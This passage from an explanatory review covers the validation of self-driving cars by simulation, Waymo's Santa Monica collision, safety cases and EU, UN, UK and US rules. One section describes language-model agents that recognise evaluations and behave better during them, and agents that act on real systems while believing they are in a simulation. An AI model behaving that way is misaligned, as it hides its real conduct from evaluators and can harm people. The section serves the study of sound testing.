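Few studies measure every stage from sensor data to safety outcomes. The review sorts measurements into four families, which are sensor data, driving behaviour, the vehicle's mechanics and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one family, and only three used all four. Eight reported how often the car passed or failed, or how often a human had to take over. The reviewers want researchers to run matched tests and publish both kinds of disagreement, with borderline cases listed separately from routine ones.

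### Traffic that doesn't react

The way other road users behave in a simulation can also make a car look more dangerous or safer than it is. Replayed traffic can hit a car that real drivers would have avoided, as Geisslinger thinks happened in the Munich planner's tests. Simulated drivers who always brake promptly would make the same car look too safe, and would make pushing into a gap look harmless.

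Researchers usually check simulated traffic against recordings of real traffic by comparing speeds, accelerations and distances between vehicles. This can show that simulated drivers resemble real ones in ordinary traffic, but it can't directly show how a particular driver would have responded if a nearby car had acted differently, because the recordings contain only what happened. Researchers can stage such an encounter on a test track, though drivers who know they are in an experiment may be unusually alert.

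Reconstructed scenes have a related weakness. *AETHER* (2026) notes that the quality of simulated camera and lidar data drops as the car leaves the recorded path. A test of whether a car should have swerved therefore puts it where the simulator has the least information. *AETHER* describes a testbed that tries to extend the sensor data beyond the recording and adds traffic, pedestrians and riders that react.

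### How often the simulated events really happen

Testers deliberately include dangerous scenarios far more often than a car would meet them in traffic, so the share of simulated runs that end badly isn't the car's failure rate on the road. Suppose half the tests include a child hidden behind a van. If the car hits the child in 10% of those tests and fails in 0.01% of the others, its overall failure rate in the simulator is about 5%.

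To estimate the failure rate on the road, the tester has to weight each type of scenario by its real frequency. If a child steps out in 1 of every 10,000 passes of a parked van, the car will fail in about 1.1 of every 10,000 passes. Outside a school at the end of lessons, the frequency might be 1 in 100, and the same simulated results would then give a failure rate of about 11 in 10,000.

Estimates of how often a situation occurs on real roads come from driving records, which contain few examples of rare events. If a fleet has met a situation four times, the long-run average for that amount of driving could plausibly be anything from one to ten, and running more simulations won't narrow that range.

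Matched runs can, however, make better use of limited real driving. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a statistical correction that, in its simplest form, is

$$\hat\mu=\bar F+\beta\,(\bar S_{\text{all}}-\bar S_{\text{paired}})$$

Here *F̄* is the average from real drives, *S̄*_paired is the simulator's average for the same drives, and *S̄*_all is its average for a much larger set. The factor *β* depends on how closely the simulated and real results are correlated. Suppose the cars' closest distance to another vehicle averaged 3.0 metres in the real drives, and the simulator gives averages of 2.8 metres for those drives and 2.6 for the larger set. With *β* = 1, the corrected estimate is 3.0 + (2.6 − 2.8) = 2.8 metres. Both simulator averages are 0.2 metres too low, and subtracting one from the other removes that error.

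In one test of this method, 138 paired drives at junctions gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have given without the simulator. The test measured the distance to the nearest vehicle, which can be recorded on every drive. The method helps much less with collisions involving children, because there are almost no real cases to pair with simulated ones. The larger set must also contain the right mix of situations, so the correction doesn't solve the problem of frequencies.

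### Software tuned to its simulator

Developers who repeatedly adjust a car until it scores well in one simulator may be fitting it to that simulator's peculiarities. The risk is greatest when the software also learns in that simulator. For example, if simulated pedestrians always stop at the kerb before crossing, the software may learn not to slow down until one has stopped.

The usual check is to test the software somewhere it has not trained. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a driving model that did its simulated practice in one simulator and was then tested in that one and two others. This is a sensible precaution, but all three simulators use scenes reconstructed from the real world and may share faults, which only a comparison with real driving can rule out.

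Such comparisons often find that simulators are better at ranking software than at predicting its performance. *DREAM* (2026) compared three control programs for a robot that placed a block in a bowl and packed fruit. The simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones in all but one case, yet the simulator ranked the programs correctly on both tasks. A developer could have used it to choose the best program, but not to decide whether that program was good enough to use.

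*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports similar evidence for cars. Xiaomi's simulator ranked six versions of its driving software in the same order as tests in real vehicles did, for both dangerous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were 0.88 and 0.84 in magnitude. With only six versions, a measured correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true one from about 0.24 to 0.99. Xiaomi also trains driving software in a simulator built on the same model. A version trained there would need a new comparison with road tests, because it might have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

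### Doyle's catch

The safety researcher David Woods gave a more general warning in 2016, which he called Doyle's catch after the control engineer John Doyle. Doyle and David Alderson had described the background in 2010. Woods argued that simulation and rapid prototyping have become so powerful that "it is relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything", provided the conditions are idealised enough. Real conditions are far from ideal, so after a successful demonstration developers still have most of their work to do in making the system robust to everything the demonstration left out.

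Several results in earlier sections have this problem. The care robot's rule enforcer chose the expected action in all 750 test cases, but it relied on a test program to indicate whether the patient was in pain. The Munich planner's simulated car followed every chosen path perfectly. Ethical tests are especially prone to the problem because they often give the machine facts that are hard to establish in practice, such as who is a child or who caused the danger.

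The argument applies best to demonstrations, where the builder wants the system to succeed and chooses the conditions. It applies less to searches for failures, because idealised conditions normally make failures harder to find. A car that hits a pedestrian in perfect light with perfect sensors would probably also do so in rain. Idealised conditions can also make a system look worse than it is. For example, the model car's camera program failed on simulated images but drove well on real ones.

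Doyle's catch is therefore a reason to remove the idealisations one at a time. The test that gave the lidar program true obstacle positions added an idealisation instead, and this showed which one mattered. Developers can also use simulation to choose which tests are worth running on a real vehicle, as Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did with a car on a test track in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

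Companies already divide testing between simulation and physical hardware. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries. One explained that software simulation may be enough to test some functions but can't expose hardware failures, delays or other physical effects, which require tests with real components or a whole vehicle. The experts also said that differences between simulation and deployment still limit how far they trust their evidence.

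### Simulators that generate their own worlds

Conventional simulators contain what programmers have built, and reconstructed ones contain what a car has recorded. Generative simulators can go beyond both. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a generative simulator called the Waymo World Model. It adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that was trained on an enormous collection of videos and generates interactive scenes.

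Engineers can control the model by specifying the car's driving actions, by arranging the roads, traffic signals and other road users, or by describing the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. They can also start from an ordinary phone or dashcam video. The model produces the camera images and lidar data that Waymo's car would receive. Because the model responds to the car's movements, the car can take a different route from the one in the recording.

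Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a *Tyrannosaurus* costume and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its cars may never record such scenes. With a simulator that can add a fallen tree or a burning street, testers have to supply less of each scene themselves, but someone still has to think of what to request.

A convincing scene can be physically wrong, because a model that learns from video learns mainly what things look like. A camera image of a snowy bridge doesn't determine how well tyres will grip it. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres to brake on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.7 and about 49 metres at 0.2, yet the two roads could look identical on camera. The model also transfers what it learned from flat video into three-dimensional lidar data, and for a scene that no Waymo car has encountered, there is no real lidar recording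 to compare with the result.

One of Waymo's published simulation examples shows a suburban cul-de-sac under still floodwater, with furniture floating in it. Two months later, a Waymo car drove into a flood in San Antonio. The accident doesn't show that the simulator was wrong, because it happened on a faster road and Waymo published the scene as an illustration, without saying what the car should do there. Besides a realistic picture, a flood test needs the right depth and current, simulated sensors that respond to water as real ones do, and a rule that the car must stop.

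A simulated scene can also be physically correct but very improbable. An engineer can request a scene with a tornado, but the result doesn't show how often cars meet tornadoes. Even without such a request, the mix of scenes would reflect the training videos, and people are more likely to film a tornado than an uneventful junction.

The reactions of simulated people matter most when Waymo's model is used, as the company suggests, to test whether its car "could have safely driven more confidently instead of yielding". If the simulated drivers give way too readily, the results will favour assertive driving. Waymo's announcement contains no measurements of this or any other error. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite the announcement in their review as a reason to test generative simulators on new viewpoints, other road users' reactions, consistency over time and agreement between sensors.

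### The child in Santa Monica

Developers also use simulation after an accident to estimate what a human driver would have done. Waymo's car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica. Waymo used simulation to estimate that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph, and said the difference demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

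Waymo described the model as peer-reviewed in its statement but did not name it. It may be the one in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), which calculates how long a driver takes to respond if their eyes are on the road when a conflict begins. That model sets a demanding standard for reactions, since real drivers sometimes look elsewhere, but it leaves out anything a driver might have done before the conflict. Waymo also uses other criteria when it approves its software.

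The phrase "same situation" suggests that the imagined driver also approached at 17 mph. To test how much depends on that, let *v* be the approach speed, *t* the delay before braking starts, *a* the deceleration and *D* the distance to the point of impact when the girl appeared. If the driver starts braking in time but can't stop, the impact speed is

$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{v^2-2a\,(D-vt)}$$

If a driver approaching at 17 mph takes 0.8 seconds to start braking, then slows by 7 metres per second every second and hits her at 14 mph, *D* must be about 7.4 metres. With the same distance, reaction time and braking, drivers approaching at other speeds would have done as follows.

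| Approach speed | Impact speed, attentive human |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | about 20 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph (Waymo's figure) |
| 15 mph | about 9 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time |

A driver at 13 mph would not have hit her, even with slower human reactions. The highest safe speed stays at about 13 or 14 mph for any assumed reaction delay from 0.5 to 1.2 seconds. The calculation ignores that a slower driver would have reached the spot later, when she might have been further across the road.

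The table also partly supports Waymo. Someone driving at the 25 mph limit would have hit the girl before starting to brake. Even at 15 mph, the limit in the zone the car had just left, an attentive human would have hit her harder than Waymo's car did. The car's quick reaction was an advantage over most of the drivers in the table, but slowing by 4 mph on the approach would have done more to protect the girl.

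So the comparison depends on how fast a careful driver would have gone. Koopman told Axios, in *Robot vs. human* (2026), that such a driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. NHTSA (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB adds that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, then turned left and driven alongside a queue of five vehicles. A parent who had done the same would have known that children were getting out of cars.

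Koopman's description is an expert's judgement about good driving and doesn't establish what drivers on that street do. Waymo (2023) measured human speeds in San Francisco and Phoenix, but grouped them by posted limit and did not adjust for school zones. A better comparison would use speeds beside a queue at school drop-off time, which a roadside camera could record in a few weeks.

Even with those measurements, evaluators would have to choose whether to compare the car with a typical driver or a careful one. If most drivers pass the queue at 22 mph, Waymo's car did much better than the typical driver but perhaps worse than a careful one. Waymo's phrase "fully attentive" covers only part of being careful. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged. The video could show whether a careful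 driver would have been warned earlier.

### Software agents that recognise tests

A driving program may perform differently in a simulator because the images are different, while a software agent built on a language model may do so because it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were tests. The best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

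An agent that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but if it does, the results can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks. If it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves in the rest as it does in real tasks, it will break the rule in only 2% of tests. Running more tests would measure that 2% more precisely but wouldn't correct the underestimate.

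Agents can also mistake the real world for a simulation. In several incidents in 2026, testers told models that they were in a simulation, but the models had access to real systems and acted on them, so the tests themselves were dangerous. An agent that believes nothing is real loses the ordinary reason for restraint, and its belief may be wrong. For example, it would be unacceptable for a self-driving car to drive through a pedestrian because it was 95% sure the pedestrian was a projection.

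An agent that behaved the same way whether or not it thought it was being tested would avoid both problems. Testers can't confirm this by asking the agent, but they can run the same task in several versions, replacing obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names and empty mailboxes, with realistic details. If the agent breaks more rules as these signs are removed, its original score was too high. Testers can also compare the results with records of the agent's ordinary work, if those records exist and the users have agreed.

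## From test results to permission to operate

Before a driverless taxi service opens, a regulator may have to judge simulated runs, track tests and driving records, each with its own weaknesses. A safety case combines this evidence. The law firm Sidley's guide to new UN rules, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes it as a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The developer makes a claim about a stated use, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A critic can then challenge one step without judging the whole car.

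### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose the developer claims that when a child steps out from behind a parked van on the approved streets, the car hits the child no more often than a careful human driver would. In this example, the careful driver hits the child in 10% of these encounters. That figure and all the others here are invented.

Simulation supplies most of the evidence. Over 10,000 runs with different vans, speeds and children, the car hits the child in 4%.

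Engineers then check the simulator by repeating some of the runs on a track with a real car and a dummy. They find that the real car needs half a metre more to stop than the simulated one. When they correct the simulator and rerun everything, the share rises to 6%.

In all these tests, the car noticed the van and slowed down for it. Road tests show whether it does so on real streets, and it turns out to miss 5% of vans. If it would hit the child in half of the encounters where it arrives at full speed, the overall share is

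$$0.95\times 6\%+0.05\times 50\%=8.2\%$$

The claim survives, but more than two-thirds of the safety margin has gone.

After release, monitoring shows whether the figures still hold. The share would reach 10% if the car missed about 9% of vans, so the safety case should name that limit and state what the operator will do if the fleet reaches it. Missed vans give a much earlier warning than collisions. If a child steps out once in 25,000 passes, a million passes include only about 40 such encounters. Over those million passes, a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 9% would add 40,000 missed vans but less than one collision.

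The careful driver's 10% is probably the easiest number to dispute. In the Santa Monica collision, the comparison with a human driver depended on how fast a careful driver would have approached. The argument can also lack an important claim. This one, for example, doesn't cover what the developer retests after a software update.

### What the European Union requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets detailed rules for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer needs approval before putting such a vehicle on the market. The approval authority examines the safety documents, makes spot checks, and tests the vehicle on a track and in traffic.

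The regulation allows simulation, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage, but not as a substitute for the required physical tests. The manufacturer must show that its simulator matches real data, has sound code, and suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. The manufacturer must also look for combinations of settings that make the simulator behave unrealistically, which should catch some of the flaws that automated searches exploit. It must estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins to match.

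The manufacturer sets a tolerance for how far simulated and real results may differ, and justifies it for the purpose of each test. There is no fixed limit. This flexibility is sensible, but it demands a lot of skill from the authority. The authority can run physical tests to check the simulator, but it may not overrule the manufacturer's judgement of its own team's expertise.

After release, the manufacturer must notify the authorities without delay of any collision in which someone needs medical help, an airbag goes off or the damage passes a threshold. It has a month to report driving outside the approved conditions, a failure to reach a safe stop, or a change made to fix a serious new problem. A yearly report gives totals per hour or per kilometre. A car that passed a school bus without touching anyone would not trigger the immediate notice, though the manufacturer would probably have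 to report the repair within a month.

The regulation's rules on ethical choices turn parts of the German code into binding law. The car must "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". When a risk to someone's life is unavoidable, the car may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. It also may not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. The selfish planner in the Munich tests, which counted only the risk to its own car, would break that rule.

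Under another clause, designers should take account of road users' vulnerability, which is harder to reconcile with the ban on considering personal characteristics. A car can allow for the vulnerability that comes from riding a bicycle without considering who the rider is, but allowing for an elderly pedestrian's vulnerability means considering age. The regulation doesn't specify how to comply with both clauses, or whether a car should save the larger number of people. None of its required track tests involves a choice between people, so an authority would have to work out from the documents how the car would choose.

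Some ordinary safety rules also contain ethical judgements. If a car cannot avoid a pedestrian who was hidden from view, it must slow by at least 20 km/h before the impact. A car that slows from 50 km/h to 30 km/h before hitting a child meets this rule. Waymo's car in Santa Monica slowed by only about 18 km/h, so it might have failed even though it hit the girl at a much lower speed. A separate clause requires cars to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but it sets no numerical limit.

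After an accident, the car must aim to stop and reach a "minimal risk condition", and it may not resume normal driving until its own checks or a human operator confirm that it is safe. This rule might not have prevented the worst part of the Cruise collision, because the car was pulling over, not resuming its journey, and its own checks had misread the crash.

The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit on acceptable risk. If driving were the only evidence, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets this limit, which would take 1,500 cars more than five years at ten hours a day. The example uses 1,500 cars because EU rules have capped registrations at that number a year for each type of driverless vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift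 the cap, but only for cars that park themselves, at no more than 30 km/h. At those speeds, the car must avoid colliding with anything in its path.

### The UN regulation

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. There are two regulations because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, takes effect only in countries that write it into their own rules.

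Both rely more on safety cases, company safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In comments to NHTSA, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) said the draft requires a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", obey traffic rules, respond properly to priority vehicles and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. The last two duties would protect people waiting for an ambulance as well as people near the car. Consumer Reports' account includes no rule for how a car should choose between people.

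GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that leaves the benchmark driver fairly open. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, and the proposal would not presume any method to be better than another. If one company assumed a driver who reacts quickly once a child appears, and another assumed a driver who had already slowed down for the school, the same car could pass against one benchmark and fail against the other.

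Manufacturers must combine simulation with track and road tests, and their testing must meet credibility criteria. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Authorities may also run their own tests to confirm a safety case.

Reporting has three levels: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant ones, and periodic reports on trends. But according to an April proposal on the reporting annex, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer need not report a car that stops successfully in an unsafe place, or a conflict that occurs while it is stopping. Under that reading, neither the Cruise car's pullover nor a taxi stalled in front of a fire engine would be reportable because of the stop alone. The Cruise collision would still be reportable because someone was hurt, but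 the stalled taxi might not be.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so a car that often ran red lights without hitting anyone could still fail.

Ministers must write a statement of safety principles after consulting representatives of industry, road users and road safety groups. The principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. The Act doesn't require roads to become safer for every group of road users, and it has no rule for choosing between victims. The statement could address both issues, and Parliament can reject it.

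The Act sets no criteria for simulators either, leaving the evidence for authorisation to more detailed rules. It is more specific about what happens after authorisation. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a report every year, and inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information can be committing a crime. This helps protect a system built on safety cases, because the company writes the argument and holds most of the evidence.

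### Recalls after release in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mostly after release, through investigations and recalls. Some states require permits, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways. The US backed the UN regulations, but its support does not change American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country decides what to incorporate, and a country that cannot adopt the text sends a written explanation.

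The American approach has advantages. Companies don't have to wait for an authority to understand new technology, and a software recall can reach a whole fleet in weeks. An approval system might not have prevented the school bus incidents, because the fault arrived in an update to cars already on the road. But an authority that had the company's safety case could have asked beforehand what the company retests when it changes how its cars predict traffic, whereas under the recall system NHTSA asked after cars had driven past children.

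If NHTSA adopts safety cases, Consumer Reports wants it to require independent checks so that the cases don't become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants crash reports to include the miles driven, any use of remote assistance and whether the car had left its operating conditions. NHTSA, however, has asked to renew its crash-reporting requirement for three years in a streamlined form. Less reporting on minor crashes may be harmless, but leaving out miles is a bigger problem because a count of crashes can't show whether a growing fleet is becoming safer.

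### How safe is safe enough

Suppose that human drivers seriously injure 100 people a year in a city, that they would injure only 60 if they were all careful and competent, and that driverless cars would injure 80. The cars are safer than the drivers they would replace but fail the careful-driver standard. If the city waits for the cars to meet that standard, 20 more people will be seriously injured each year than if it allowed them now.

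That is a strong case for early release. Delay also harms people, although nobody can name them afterwards. Developers may also learn little by waiting, because no test produced anything like the San Francisco power cut. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk would seem to allow these cars because it compares them with manually driven vehicles, although manufacturers must also consider data on careful drivers. The UN and British standards would not allow them.

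The total may hide who gets hurt, however:

| Serious injuries a year | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

Pedestrians are now worse off by a quarter, and most of them never agreed to the change. Someone who cares only about total harm should still release the cars, but someone who thinks a benefit to passengers can't justify a new danger to others should first demand a fix. Better data won't resolve this disagreement, because both sides already accept the figures in the table.

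People also disagree about whether anyone knows the total. A new fleet has driven too little to establish its death rate, and one bad software update can quickly spoil a good safety record. A notorious early failure could also set back a technology that would have saved many lives. Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, so the debate about them is now less about their average crash rate than about how they behave around school buses, road workers and emergency crews.

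EU law requires the manufacturer to show both that the car doesn't increase risk overall and that it doesn't increase risk in any safety-relevant scenario. The second requirement would probably protect the pedestrians in the table, but much depends on how the manufacturer divides up the scenarios. Suppose 900 adults and 100 children step out from behind vans. Human drivers hit 10% of each group, or 100 people. The car hits 5% of the adults and 30% of the children, or 75 people. The car passes if all hidden pedestrians are treated as one scenario, but fails if children are treated as a separate one.

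Dividing scenarios more finely exposes more unfairness but leaves less evidence for each scenario. If an authority checked 200 scenarios with a test that wrongly fails an adequate car 5% of the time, a car as good as a human in all of them would fail about ten on average. Requiring proof for every rare harm would keep out good cars along with bad ones, and for the rarest harms the proof would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

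Demanding proof is much more reasonable when people can name the hazard in advance. A developer can stage a stopped school bus, a coned-off lane or a fire engine on a track in a few days, and the people at risk gain nothing from skipping the test. For hazards that nobody has thought of, limiting the number of cars in the fleet does more good than adding tests. If an unknown fault injures one person per thousand cars before engineers find and fix it, a fleet of 1,500 injures one or two people and a fleet of 100,000 injures a hundred. Raising the limit in stages delays some of the benefit, but far less than keeping every car off the road until its developer has proved that it can handle the rarest cases.
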